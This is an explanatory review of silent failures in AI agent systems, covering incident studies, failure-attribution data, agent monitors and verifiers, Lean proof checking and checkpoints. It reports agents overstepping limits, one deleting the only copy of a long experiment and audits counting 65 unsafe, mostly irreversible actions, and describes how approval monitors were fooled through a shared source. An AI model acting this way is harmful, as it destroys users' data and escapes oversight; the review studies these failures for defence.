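*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes a personal assistant that has run continuously on one Mac since March 2026. About 40 scheduled jobs collect notes, summarise them with language models, and send the results to the user as chat messages. Wu built and operates the system with Claude's help. Between 9 April and 2 June, Wu, also with Claude's help, documented 22 incidents in which something was failing but every automated check reported no problem. These failures went undetected for between 13 hours and 60 days.

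The system had 4,286 unit tests, which test small pieces of code, and 827 further checks on its configuration and behaviour. Yet in about 70% of cases a person found the problem by reading what the system sent out. Typical first signs were a digest that looked shallow or an analysis that hadn't arrived. Wu sorts the incidents by how the error escaped notice:

| How the error escaped notice | Incidents | Example |
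|---|---|---|
| The live machine behaved differently from the development machine | 1 | A standard command was missing on the Mac, so a safety wrapper reported every tool as unavailable |
| The code rested on an assumption that was false in live use | 4 | A program looked for a file in three wrong places and ran without it for five days |
| Some layer swallowed the error or removed its cause | 5 | A used-up quota reached the user as "502: Bad Gateway" |
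| The system turned bad input into a plausible report | 4 | An error page became news of a crisis |
| Somebody missed an operational step, or a diagnostic tool was blind to the fault | 8 | A finished daily job never ran because nobody had scheduled it |

Most of these incidents began in ordinary software rather than in a model's decision, so they are better evidence about late discovery than about agents' early mistakes. The shortest incident did begin with the agent. After dealing with an alert, it wrote "task complete" notes into a file named HEARTBEAT.md, which it treated as scratch paper but which the harness reserves. When that file contains any text, the model is instructed to answer with a fixed code if nothing needs attention, and the harness removes the code from outgoing messages. The user got no replies for 13 hours.

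The 60-day incident was less silent, since backups to an external disk kept failing with a permission error. Wu tested and rejected six explanations over several weeks. Wu elsewhere calls the episode a 60-day investigation, so the operators evidently knew for much of that time that the backups were failing, but they didn't know why. macOS was denying disk access both to scheduled programs and to the tools the operators were using to investigate. Those tools returned empty output, which the operators' diagnosis scripts recorded as normal.

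The 70% figure partly reflects how Wu chose the incidents. It covers only failures that the checks had missed, because a failure that the tests caught in time never became a silent incident. Wu also spent half an hour a week reading the output as a user would, and acknowledges that this unusual attentiveness may have raised the share. Somebody who skimmed the digests might have found fewer of these failures, and later.

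The study excludes failures that were still silent when it ended, so the longest silent periods may well exceed 60 days. The frequencies come from a single system, and Wu and Claude classified the incidents without an independent annotator. Claude also drafted the paper. Wu has published all 22 incident reports, so others can at least examine the individual cases.

### An error page that became news of a crisis

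One of the assistant's nightly jobs reads about 290 notes and looks for themes that connect them. A language model first extracts the main points from the notes, and the program stores them. A second model call then combines the stored points into a digest for the user.

One night a note contained a malformed character copied from a web page. The program crashed while writing its request to the model and sent only part of it. The receiving software rejected the fragment with "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON", a routine error for a badly formed request. The job logged this message to standard output, where the program also collected the model's answers, so the program stored the error message as if it were a point from the notes.

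By the second stage the store was full of such messages. The model, which had instructions to find themes, wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" that had not occurred. Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models. The system sent the analysis to the user as a routine digest. Wu calls this behaviour "fail-plausible".

Wu credits most of the improvement to a three-character change, ">&2", which sends log messages to a separate channel so that they can no longer be mistaken for content. Wu also added code to clean up malformed characters and instructions telling the model not to invent things. A user who suspected the digest would naturally start with the model, and might give it similar instructions.

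### A flaw in published research data

Researchers have also published data containing an early processing error and learned of it later. The Who&When logs came out in 2025, and in November 2026 Wang and colleagues reported that 25 of the 184 logs (about 14%) end with an answer the harness produced after a content filter had stopped the orchestrator.

They found this by accident. While annotating runs for their own study, they kept seeing runs end with the provider's refusal, so they searched the text of the whole collection for it. By then, the human labels already blamed other agents for most of these failures, usually the web surfer. Researchers also use these labels to score automatic methods for finding the responsible agent, so a method that makes the same mistake of blaming the web surfer is marked correct.

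Some of the labels in these runs may be correct, since the web surfer could have made a mistake that would have ruined the run even without the filter. But a developer who relied on the labels and improved the web surfer would have left the filter and the harness that masked it unchanged. Wang and colleagues recommend that benchmarks mark such runs and that evaluations count them separately from agents' errors.

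### Why late discovery can misdirect a repair

These cases suggest that a repair can fix the visible result without fixing the cause. People begin a repair with what they can see, and when an error surfaces late, that may be many steps, and several files or programs, away from where the error began. The same symptom could also have come from a different origin, so the symptom alone doesn't identify the cause.

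In the example of the agent that mistook a shop's euro prices for dollars, suppose the owner notices the wrong total a month later and corrects it. The price file is still wrong because the agent overwrote it, so the next report will be wrong too. If the owner restores the file from a backup, the next report will be right, unless the harness has stored the agent's note that the prices are in dollars. In that case, the agent will convert them again. Each repair works for a while, so the owner has no particular reason to look further.

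Wu records several repairs that missed the cause. During the backup investigation, the operators corrected a real fault in the ownership of some files, but the backups kept failing because that fault was unrelated. In another incident, five successive fixes failed to solve a problem that needed one file copied. Wu thinks working with Claude adds to the risk, because an AI collaborator can match a symptom to a plausible fix very quickly. The operators' rules therefore require a full account of the causal chain before anyone changes code.

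The used-up quota shows how the cause of a failure can be lost before the user sees the error. One model's provider refused requests because the system had used up its free allowance, and said so in its reply. The first program to receive the reply wrapped it in a general "502" error. The next program didn't read the body of that error, and the last one kept only the code and its standard description. After two days of failed digests, the user had a message that suggested a network fault. Restarting the network equipment would have been a sensible response to the only evidence the user had.

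Even a wrong repair can appear to work if the failure is intermittent. Suppose a nightly job fails one night in ten, somebody changes something irrelevant, and the next week passes without trouble. With no repair at all, the chance of seven good nights in a row is

0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48,

so the quiet week is weak evidence that the change helped. It takes 29 good nights before that chance falls below 5%. The backup failure was easier to judge, because it continued after the wrong repair.

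The argument also applies to agents. Zhao and colleagues and Wang and colleagues found that agents repair the wrong problem during a run, or make a new plan from the same false belief. Early discovery therefore doesn't guarantee a good repair either.

### How much a symptom reveals about its origin

If each symptom had one usual origin, late discovery would matter less, because a developer could go straight from one to the other. Wang and colleagues tested this by giving each of their 95 failed runs standard labels for its symptoms as well as recording where the error began. One label, "incorrect verification", means that something checked the work and wrongly approved it. It applied to 44 runs with five kinds of origin:

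| Origin of the error | All 95 failed runs | The 44 with incorrect verification |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decision despite adequate information | 42% | 36% |
| Invented fact or result | 26% | 36% |
| Misread or dropped observation | 11% | 9% |
| Corrupted handoff between agents | 8% | 14% |
| Defective brief | 4% | 5% |
| Tool or environment fault | 8% | 0% |

The two columns are similar, so a developer who learns that a verifier approved bad work still knows little about where the error started. Always guessing "wrong decision" would be right for 42% of all runs and 36% of those with this label. A perfect remedy for invented facts would remove the original error in 16 of the 44 runs. Some of those 16 might still fail, because about a third of all runs had a second, independent fault.

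The other common labels were no more specific. Each covered between 4 and 11 combinations of the phase in which the error began and the kind of state it first corrupted. Runs had about three labels each, so a developer might combine them to narrow the search, but Wang and colleagues don't report how well that would work.

This supports the claim that one symptom can have several origins, but it doesn't show that developers respond to the symptom, because nobody repaired these systems and reran them. One instance of Claude also assigned both the labels and the origin for each run, so one judgment may have influenced the other.

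The origin of an error matters even if the verifier can be improved, because errors with different origins need different checks. A verifier that caught every kind of error would have saved all 44 runs, wherever they went wrong, but telling the existing verifier to be more careful would not add any of these checks.

### What Wu's audit measured

Partway through the study, Wu reviewed the first 15 incidents to see whether the automatic checks that existed at the time could have caught them. The checks would not have fully caught any of the incidents, but they could have given a partial warning for two. In 12 cases, the checks did not cover that kind of problem because nobody had thought of it.

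The study includes only failures that occurred while the checks reported no problem, so the 15 incidents exclude any that the checks caught. The 0% is therefore almost no evidence of how many other failures the checks prevented.

In 13 of the 15 cases (87%), Wu also judged that the checks added after the incident would be at least half effective at preventing the same kind of failure in future. These judgments were made by the people who wrote the checks. Wu did not count attempted recurrences, so the 87% is a share of incidents and not the share of recurrences that were stopped.

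Deliberately breaking the system gives better evidence. The operators recreated ten known incidents and six suspected weaknesses, and after they added checks for the gaps this exposed, the checks caught all sixteen. Similar tests revealed that 67 existing checks had been running empty code for months and passing every time. A check added after a late discovery may therefore do nothing, and deliberately breaking the system is a quick way to find out whether it works.

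Whether a mistake recurred after a repair seems to depend on how widely the operators applied the lesson. In one case they fixed a script that used a software library without loading it. Two days later an automated tool introduced the same mistake into eight other scripts. By contrast, Wu reports that no mistake recurred after the operators had written a program to search all the code for it. They had 14 such programs by the end.

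That record covers weeks at most, so some mistakes may not have had time to return. The checks still seem to have been good at preventing repeats, but new kinds of silent failure kept appearing at a roughly constant rate. One repair, a helper that retried failed commands, caused a new failure by silently stopping twenty scripts halfway through.

### When a late repair can reach the cause

The delay matters less if somebody has kept a complete log and can run the work again. They can trace a wrong figure back to the first step where it appears, restore the state just before that step, and rerun the work with and without the suspected cause. Because an agent may act differently each time, they would have to run each version several times. If the failure mostly disappears without the suspected cause and returns with it, they have good evidence that the cause is right, and don't have to wait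 weeks to see whether the failure recurs. Shen and colleagues restarted failed coding runs, which shows that the necessary state can be rebuilt, at least for coding tasks in a test environment.

The logs often contain enough evidence to start tracing an error. In 68 of their 95 failed runs, Wang and colleagues found that an observation or message had contradicted the error before the failure appeared. The agents acted on it in only 7 runs, but a person could still find it in the log a month later.

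Replay is harder when the work depended on outside services, which may have changed since. A simulation can stand in for them. In the test of past coding tasks, OpenAI had a language model imitate the tools' responses, then asked GPT-5.6 Sol to identify the original in each pair of original and simulated runs. Sol mistook GPT-6 Astra's simulated version for the original 42.6% of the time, where 50% would be chance. The simulation was fairly realistic, but it covered only the last turn of each task, and a simulated service can't show how the real one behaved on the day of the error.

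Some repairs also succeed without reaching the origin. The false platform crisis began with a malformed character, and web pages will always contain more of those. Wu distinguishes such a trigger from the design flaw that spreads its effects and from whatever hides them. Giving log messages their own channel stopped all error messages from entering the digest by that route, whether the cause was a malformed character, a used-up quota or something nobody had foreseen. The repair would have worked just as well if Wu had never found the character, although the digest would still have been missing some of its input.

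According to Wu, every recurrence in the study followed a repair that dealt only with the trigger. This may be partly hindsight, because it is easy to call a repair too narrow once it has failed. But a developer who finds a late error can still use the distinction between trigger and route by asking whether a different initial mistake would have spread the same way. If so, blocking that route is more useful than correcting the first mistake, and it doesn't require reconstructing the whole run.

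Neither kind of repair corrects what the system has already delivered. Separating the log messages doesn't tell a reader who believed the digest that it was wrong, and restoring the shop's price file doesn't change the reports sent while it was wrong. Somebody has to find out which results used the wrong data and who received them, and that list grows until someone finds the error.

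## Checking the work before it is finished

An early error does less harm if someone finds it while the agent is still working. Intermediate verification means any check of the work before the task is finished. The website agent could have checked its work at step 3 by printing the name of its current folder. Then it would have had to repeat one command instead of losing a whole site.

A check can expose an error only if it covers something the error has affected and compares it with a correct standard. Common kinds of check differ in what they cover and what they compare it with.

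### What each kind of check can see

By step 10 of the website run, the agent had been writing pages in the wrong folder for several steps, believing that it was inside the repository. Each kind of check would have had different material to work with:

| Kind of check | What it reads | What it would probably have found |
|---|---|---|
| Self-review | The agent's own context | Little, because the context held the false belief and no error message |
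| Independent model as judge | The log, the files or both | Perhaps that no output had confirmed the change of folder |
| Test | The files, against a condition set in advance | The error, but only if the test looked for the pages in the repository |
| Re-reading the environment | The current state of the machine | The wrong folder, immediately |
| Recorded sources for stored facts | The observation behind each belief | No observation behind "I am in the repository" |
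| Requirements fixed at the start | The original request | Nothing alone, but another check could compare the files with it |

Self-review takes the least effort of these checks but is often the weakest, since the agent rereads the same context that produced the mistake. An agent needs something to compare a plausible value with before it can doubt that value. Wang and colleagues cite Kraishan's *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), an experiment that deliberately put faults in the results of agents' tools. The agents reported 91% of explicit error messages but only 59% of wrong values that looked believable.

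A second model doesn't share the agent's commitment to a plan, but it may share its evidence. The chance that two checks both miss an error is

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed).

Suppose two checks each miss 40% of errors. If their misses are independent, 16% of errors get past both. If both read the same misleading report, the second may miss nearly everything the first missed, so close to 40% get past both. Zanolini's *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (2026) found this problem in models that approve payments. Every reliable way of fooling them used a source that several of them shared. At the same level of safety, a rule that counted independent sources blocked 0.9% of correct payments, while the best rule that counted votes blocked 7.4%.

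Recording sources works best against invented facts, because a harness can refuse to store any claim that no observation supports. A claim from a misread page would pass this rule because it has a source, but a later agent could reopen the page. In the hypothetical museum example, the web surfer received "1962" without a link to the page it came from, so it could not reopen that page.

Setting the requirements in writing at the start protects against a different problem, in which the agent gradually comes to follow its plan instead of the original task. In the sudo run, a written requirement that the folder be at /srv/shared would have given the final check the right path. If the original request is wrong, though, the written requirements will contain the same error.

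People can also choose checks that don't bear on the error. Wang and colleagues describe a study in which 36 participants oversaw a coding agent. They felt confident but missed silent defects, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would distinguish a sound result from a faulty one.

### Contrary evidence that nobody used

More checking would not help much if agents ignored the results. In 68 of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied (72%), there was evidence against the error before the failure appeared. In 32 of those 68, the evidence was already there when the agent made the mistake.

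In 60 of the 68 runs (88%), an agent received the evidence but no agent acted on it. In 41 of those runs no agent mentioned the evidence, and in the other 19 an agent acknowledged it and carried on.

A deviation was flagged in 29 of the 95 runs (31%). The agent that had made the error, or its orchestrator, flagged it in 17 runs, a tool or verifier in 9, and another agent in 3. Flags were more common in Magentic-One, whose orchestrator keeps a record of progress and can detect when the agents are repeating the same steps. Its new plans still contained the false belief, so the loops usually returned in another form. Only four responses in the 95 runs removed part of the wrong state, and none removed all of it.

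The 88% comes from a sample of only failed runs, so it does not measure how often agents ignore evidence in general. Zhao and colleagues found that agents responded to at least one error signal in 92% of successful runs, compared with 37% of failed runs, where only responses up to lock-in were counted.

An agent can notice an error without acting on it, or act on it but repair the wrong thing. Rahman and colleagues found that, in both software and terminal tasks, agents that noticed their first mistake solved the task about as often as those that didn't. A check that only adds a warning to the context may therefore change nothing. The harness could instead block the next action until the agent has tested the relevant assumption, for example by listing the current folder to confirm that it is the expected one.

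Wang and colleagues use invented numbers to show how much repair could matter. At each step, sound work has a 3% chance of going wrong, and work that has gone wrong has a 5% chance of becoming a permanent failure. Without repair, about 10% of runs avoid permanent failure for 100 steps. If the agent also has a 25% chance at each step of repairing work that has gone wrong, about 60% of runs avoid it, even though errors enter at the same rate.

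### Which checks would have reached the errors

For each failed run, Wang and colleagues also recorded which kinds of control would have seen the error and been able to act on the state it affected. They marked one as the most direct:

| Control | Would have reached the error | Most direct control |
|---|---|---|
| Independent judge | 70 runs (74%) | 11 runs |
| Requirements fixed at the start | 64 (67%) | 17 |
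| Re-reading the environment | 41 (43%) | 17 |
| Rule for stopping a stalled run | 38 (40%) | 14 |
| Recorded sources for stored facts | 36 (38%) | 20 |
| Human review | 31 (33%) | 0 |
| Rules that block certain actions | 30 (32%) | 3 |
| Tests | 20 (21%) | 8 |
| Rules for coordination between agents | 18 (19%) | 4 |
| Separation of trusted instructions from other data | 4 (4%) | 1 |
| Restoring a checkpoint | 1 (1%) | 0 |

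These figures are based on Claude's judgment, after reading each log, of what a control would have seen. Nobody reran the agents with the control in place. Describing an error as "reached" also assumes that the control would recognise it. If an independent judge recognised half of the errors within its reach, it would catch 37% of these failures, and the agents would still have to respond correctly.

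The judge's first-place ranking adds little to the finding that 72% of the runs contained evidence the working agent ignored. Wang and colleagues had in mind a judge that reads this evidence, so a figure near 74% follows almost directly.

Recorded sources applied to only about half as many runs as the judge did, but they were the most direct control in 20 runs, more than any other control. Most of those 20 runs began with an invented fact, which a harness could have rejected before any other agent used it, whereas a judge would probably have found it after the agents had built on it.

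The figure for tests is probably low because most of the runs answered questions from the web, where a program can seldom check the answer in advance. The order could be quite different in software projects, which usually come with tests.

### A monitor that reads unfinished runs

Zhao and colleagues tested one kind of check on real logs. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the first part of a run, without the outcome, and asked whether the run had already passed lock-in. The test used 2,659 such parts from 600 runs, half of which were failures. In one version the model was given only the task's name, and in the other it was also given the core requirements.

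Recall, the share of locked-in failures that the monitor recognised, was low in both versions, but the requirements helped:

| Cause of the decisive error | Recall with the task name only | Recall with the requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Problem in the environment | 38% | 42% |
| False premise | 15% | 32% |
| Gap in capability | 12% | 30% |
| Ignored requirement | 3% | 22% |
| All failures | 18.2% | 28.8% |

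A broken environment produces errors that are visible in the log. But when an agent fails to set a file's permissions, the log may show no errors, and the monitor can detect the omission only if it has the task's requirements. Even with the requirements, it missed more than three quarters of these cases.

When the monitor raised an alarm, it was right 82% of the time. But it flagged only 3.7% to 8.7% of failures before lock-in, and its median lead over lock-in was zero steps. The median fix window is only one step, so a monitor has little time to warn of a failure before lock-in.

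An alarm at lock-in could still be useful, because a person or a fresh agent might fix what the original agent did not. It would also save the steps that agents otherwise spend repairing the wrong thing or running checks that cannot change the outcome. Zhao and colleagues didn't test whether acting on the alarms would have rescued any runs.

### Finding the first mistake in a whole run

Reading a complete run should be easier, because the judge can also see what happened later. Rahman and colleagues asked six models to read runs that contained a mistake and name the step of the first one. The figures are the percentages of runs in which a model chose exactly the step that the human annotators had marked:

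| Judge | Software | Terminal | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 27% | 30% | 58% |
| GPT-5.5 | 22% | 32% | 63% |
| Qwen 3.5-397B | 19% | 23% | 53% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 18% | 28% | 37% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 12% | 32% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7% | 25% | 39% |

None of the six models found the first mistake in as many as a third of the software runs or the terminal runs. The science runs were much shorter, averaging about 12 steps for those with a mistake, so the models had fewer steps to choose from. All six models are now behind the best ones, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of the test with their successors.

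The exact score is demanding. GPT-5.5 came within three steps of the marked mistake in 49% of software runs and 54% of terminal runs, which would often be close enough for a developer reading the log. Some of the error may also come from the labels, since human annotators don't always agree on the step.

Rahman and colleagues conclude that models find it much easier to tell whether a run contains a mistake than to say where. They measured this with F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of a judge's alarms that are right:

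F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

On software and terminal tasks, the best judges barely beat a program that calls every run faulty. Such a program would have a recall of 100% and a precision equal to the share of runs that contain a mistake, which was 51% for software and 75% for terminal tasks in the benchmark. Its F1 would be 67.5% for software and 85.7% for terminal tasks, compared with 69.9% and 88.2% for the best judges. Detection was clearly better than this baseline only on the science runs, where GPT-5.5 scored 80% and the program would score 54%.

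The models also made different kinds of errors. GPT-5.5 caught 82% of the faulty software runs, but its precision implies that it also flagged about 55% of the sound ones. On terminal tasks it flagged about 80% of the sound runs. Claude Opus 4.6 flagged only about 17% of the sound software runs but missed 68% of the faulty ones. A developer who wanted few missed errors would choose GPT-5.5 and one who wanted few interruptions would choose Claude Opus 4.6, but neither model would work well.

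Models do better on shorter runs with more general tool use. For *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 20 models label every step of 1,000 runs, which averaged between 3 and 16 agent steps depending on the task and outcome. The best model, a thinking version of Gemini 3 Flash, identified the first error correctly in 65.8% of runs. This score also credits models for recognising that a run has no error, so it is not directly comparable with the exact scores above. The two models that Fan and colleagues examined in detail tended to call steps correct when they weren't, and had particular trouble with steps that were harmless but achieved nothing.

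*Error Trace Regression* uses statistics rather than a model's judgment to estimate where a run became likely to fail, comparing each step with the normal range of steps in healthy runs. It identified the root-cause step with a sensitivity of 0.81, compared with 0.47 for a method based on the probability the agent's own model assigned to each step. Sensitivity doesn't measure how often a method wrongly flags a sound step. The method needs the full log, so it diagnoses errors only after the run.

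### How a small verifier learned to do better

Rahman and colleagues suspected that judges were limited by too little training in judging rather than by their size. They trained Scout, a verifier with 4 billion parameters, from a small open version of Qwen3, using software and terminal runs in which every step was already labeled correct or incorrect.

The labels gave no reasons, so Gemini 3 Flash wrote an explanation for each run using the correct labels. Scout first learned to imitate the explanations whose verdicts matched every label, from 1,904 runs. It then trained by writing its own explanations, which a reward program scored against the labels.

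The reward needed some care, because most steps in a run are correct. Take an invented run of 30 steps, 3 of them wrong. A verifier that calls every step correct gets all 27 sound steps right and none of the wrong ones. Averaging the two rates would give it 0.5 for finding nothing. For runs with mistakes, Rahman and colleagues instead multiplied the rates, which gives zero. A verifier that finds two of the three wrong steps and falsely accuses three sound ones gets

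(24/27) × (2/3) ≈ 0.59.

This product made up 70% of the reward, and the other 30% depended on whether Scout correctly judged that the run contained a mistake.

Scout located the first mistake more accurately than the much larger judges on runs it had not seen in training. Fan and colleagues' results also suggest that training helps. After they trained a model on 800 of their labelled runs, its accuracy on individual steps of the other 200 rose from 55.3% to 74.6%.

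Rahman and colleagues then used Scout to choose among several finished attempts at the same task. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the attempts Scout rated highest succeeded 90.2% of the time, compared with 81.8% for a single attempt by Claude Opus 4.6. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 84.3% when it chose from the same attempts. Most of Scout's training runs came from an earlier version of this benchmark, so some of the gain may reflect familiarity with similar tasks.

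The gains elsewhere were smaller. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software tasks, the success rate rose from 75.6% to 78.0%, but another agent in the comparison, Gemini 3.5 Flash, scored 76.8% with one attempt. On the science tasks, which Scout was not trained on, the rate rose from 50.1% to 53.2%.

Choosing among finished runs cannot undo what the rejected runs did. In a benchmark, the rejected runs only use up computing time, because each attempt has its own copy of the machine. But if five attempts at a real task each email a customer, the customer gets five emails, whichever attempt Scout selects. If each attempt has a 1% chance of deleting something important, the chance that at least one of the five does so is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5%.

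The chosen run may have done damage. In one run that the benchmark scored as solved, the agent ran out of disk space and deleted the contents of the largest folder it could find, which held the only copy of a long experiment. Rahman and colleagues' audit found 65 unsafe actions, three quarters of them irreversible. The step labels marked 54% of the unsafe actions as correct, so a verifier that reproduced the labels perfectly would have approved those too.

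Rahman and colleagues suggest that a verifier could also watch a run in progress and stop the agent at its first mistake. That would come closer to preventing damage, but they tested Scout on finished runs. During a run, a verifier would have to judge each step without knowing what followed, as the monitor in Zhao and colleagues' study did.

### How false alarms add up

The monitor in that study raised false alarms on only 2% to 3% of the early parts of successful runs. This sounds harmless, but a long run gives it many chances to be wrong. If each check has a 2.5% chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one in 20 checks is

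1 − 0.975²⁰ ≈ 0.40.

About 40% of sound runs would then suffer an interruption.

As agents improve, false alarms make up a larger share of all alarms. Suppose an agent succeeds in 900 of 1,000 runs. Checking each run 20 times would interrupt about 357 of the successful ones. If the monitor also detected 29 of the 100 failures, only 29 of the 386 runs with an alarm, or about 8%, would be failing. Zhao and colleagues measured the 82% precision on a sample in which half of the runs had failed.

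In practice, checks of the same run are not independent. A monitor that flags an unusual method as an error will probably do so at every check, so its false alarms fall on fewer runs and the 40% figure is likely too high. Waiting for two alarms in a row before interrupting a run would cut the share of sound runs interrupted to about 1% if checks were independent. But it would also delay every true alarm by one check, which may be longer than the typical fix window.

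The harm from a false alarm depends on what the alarm triggers. Abandoning a sound run after 80 steps wastes all of them, while printing the current folder or rerunning a test takes only one extra step. A harness can therefore use an unreliable monitor if an alarm first triggers a quick, reliable check, and the work stops only if that check fails.

### Proofs that a computer checks

Mathematics allows much stricter checking of intermediate steps. In the proof language Lean, an agent writes each definition and each step of an argument as code, and a program called the kernel checks whether the step follows from what came before. Lean immediately rejects any step that doesn't, so the agent cannot carry an invalid step forward by overlooking a message or believing its own summary.

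Proof checkers such as Lean have let agents build chains of reasoning far longer than anyone could check by hand. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes a complete Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of finite groups, which mathematicians use to describe symmetry. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Staff at the company Axiom Math directed dozens of agents, which produced about 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days.

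The work exposed a human error that had gone unnoticed for forty years. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, reports a flaw in a published argument for one part of the proof, the Unbalanced Group Theorem. A Chinese news article, 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), says that a key claim in a 1986 proof was false and that the group PSL₂(49) is a counterexample. The team worked with two specialists in the field, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, and proved a new theorem that let the argument avoid the false claim.

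The proof assistant Lean cannot check whether a definition means what its author intended, because a definition is not a statement that can be true or false. Suppose an agent defines a prime as any positive whole number with no divisors except 1 and itself, which wrongly includes 1. Lean accepts the definition, and the agent can still prove that there are infinitely many primes. The error surfaces only when the agent tries to prove that every whole number above 1 has a single factorisation into primes, since 6 is now both 2 × 3 and 1 × 2 × 3. This could happen a thousand steps after the definition, with every step in between correct.

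Such an error may never surface if the wrong definition makes the work easier. For example, if "simple group" were defined so that no group could qualify, the classification would be trivially true. The mathematician John Baez mentions a real case in which Aristotle, a program from the company Harmonic, found a trivial proof of problem 480 on Paul Erdős's list because the Lean version of the problem contained an error. The proof was valid but did not answer Erdős's original question.

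The risk is greatest when the same agent writes both the statement and the proof. When researchers give Axiom's system a new problem in ordinary language, the model translates it into Lean before proving it, according to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026). The checker then verifies every step of the proof but not the translation.

But a wrong definition can do less damage in Lean than a false belief can do in an ordinary run. If the definitions behind the final statement are right, the theorem is true, even if the agents used some bad definitions along the way, because every step from them was valid. To trust the classification, a mathematician can concentrate on the Lean definitions of "simple group" and of each family on the list, and leave most of the 43 million lines to the kernel. The website run had no such shortcut, so someone would have had to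 check the agent's belief at step 2.

No one seems to have published a case of a wrong definition in Axiom's proof so far, though the proof has been public only since late October. A team led from Tsinghua University met a related problem while formalising part of the same classification. *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (韩, 2026) reports that two classic sources used conflicting definitions and that the team's system resolved the conflict. The longest chain of dependent results in that project has 458 levels, so an unresolved conflict near the bottom could have caused problems far from its origin. The system adds an independent review to Lean's checks and passes doubtful material to people.

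A proof checker also doesn't keep a project on course. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how dozens of Claude agents finished formalizing the proof in 11 days, proving 30,300 theorems along the way. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, an earlier attempt had failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together. Lean could check that each theorem was proved correctly, but not whether the project needed that theorem next. The successful attempt used a shared map of all the statements, with a plain-language description of each.

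Mathematicians can test a definition by proving facts that should hold if it is right. For the faulty definition of a prime, trying to prove that 1 is not prime would expose the mistake immediately. In *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean*, Höhn (2026) does this on a larger scale, building many of the groups on the classification's list and proving that each is simple and how many elements it has. For example, M₁₁, the smallest of the 26 sporadic groups (those outside the list's infinite families), should have 7,920 elements, so a definition that gave any other number would be wrong. Passing such a test doesn't prove that a definition is right, but it rules out many possible mistakes.

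These tests matter more when other people reuse the definitions. In November, Axiom released *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean*, a library of about 16 million lines that covers a standard reference work on algebraic geometry. Researchers and agents can import its definitions into new proofs. A mistake in a definition would carry over into every proof that relied on it, and Lean would still accept those proofs.

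## Checkpoints: when to save and what restoring cannot fix

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the state that lets the agent go back to an earlier, sound point when a check finds an error. Whoever builds the harness has to decide what each checkpoint contains, how often to save one and how long to keep it.

### What a checkpoint contains

An agent's state is stored in several places. Its files are on disk, and the harness stores the conversation and any long-term notes. Programs the agent has started, such as a web server or a Python session with variables defined, keep their state in the machine's memory.

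*Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 checkpoint systems and found that most save only part of an agent's state. LangGraph and CrewAI, two frameworks for building agents, save messages, intermediate results and pending work, but not files. Coding agents mostly save project files. E2B, which provides isolated machines for agents, can copy a whole machine, including its memory and running programs, whenever a developer's code requests it.

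A harness that saves only files and the conversation loses background programs, open connections and live Python variables when it restores. *TenonAgent* (2026) shuts down an agent's machine and rebuilds it later, but only if the agent's next actions need only the saved files and conversation. If the agent depends on a server it started earlier, the machine stays running. *DeltaBox* (Dong and Du, 2026) saves files and memory together as one consistent state. Saving takes about 11 milliseconds and happens while the model is generating its answer. Restoring takes about 2 milliseconds.

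Anthropic and Cursor document what their coding agents save, and Google's *Checkpointing* and Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* do the same for Gemini CLI and Replit Agent. Wu, Li and colleagues describe two more, Cline and Hermes:

| Agent | What it saves | When it saves | What a restore leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Files changed with its editing tools; the conversation | Before each user prompt | Changes made by shell commands; most edits by subagents |
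| Cursor (July 2025) | The agent's changes to the code | Automatically | The user's own edits |
| Gemini CLI | Project files; the conversation; the tool call about to run | Before that call, if the user has turned saving on | Files outside the project |
| Replit Agent | Files, conversation, agent memory, settings and database | At milestones, after testing, and before critical repairs | The database, unless the user selects it; the live database in any case |
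| Cline | Project files, linked to a point in the task history | After file edits and terminal commands | Running programs; files outside the project |
| Hermes | Project files | Before file edits and commands it recognises as destructive, if the user has turned saving on | Files over 10 MB; most of the conversation |

Some of the most damaging errors fall within these gaps. Antigravity emptied about 54 files with a Python command, a kind of change that Claude Code's checkpoints don't track. After a faulty database migration, a Replit user who rolls back with the default settings gets the old code but keeps the damaged database. Claude Code saves once per prompt, so an agent that works through 200 steps on a single prompt has only one checkpoint, from before it started.

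### How often to save against crashes

A crash is the simpler case, because everyone notices it immediately. Suppose a save costs as much as C steps of work, the agent saves after every W steps, and each step has a probability h of crashing. Saving then adds C/W to the cost of each useful step. A crash comes on average halfway between two saves, so the agent has to redo W/2 steps, which adds hW/2 per step. The total overhead is

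C/W + hW/2.

The derivative with respect to W is −C/W² + h/2. Setting it to zero gives the best interval:

W = √(2C/h).

Engineers call this the Young/Daly formula, after John Young, who published it in 1974, and J. T. Daly, who refined it in 2006. *A survey on checkpointing strategies* (Bautista-Gomez, Benoit and colleagues, 2024) derives it in the same way for supercomputers. The time needed to load a save doesn't affect the interval, because each crash requires one load however far apart the saves are. With one crash per 1,000 steps and saves that each take as long as half a step, an agent should save about every 32 steps, for an overhead of about 3%.

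The formula assumes that redoing work takes as long as doing it the first time. But a restarted agent works out the solution again rather than repeating its old steps, and it may finish faster. In *RippleCP*, Akewar and Ranjan (2026) made a coding agent running on GPT-5.4 fail at chosen points in 12 software tasks, then compared its recovery with and without a particular checkpoint. The first checkpoint in a run protected 157 seconds of work and saved 100 seconds, or 64% of that time. A second one, taken a step later, protected 42 seconds of work and saved no measurable time.

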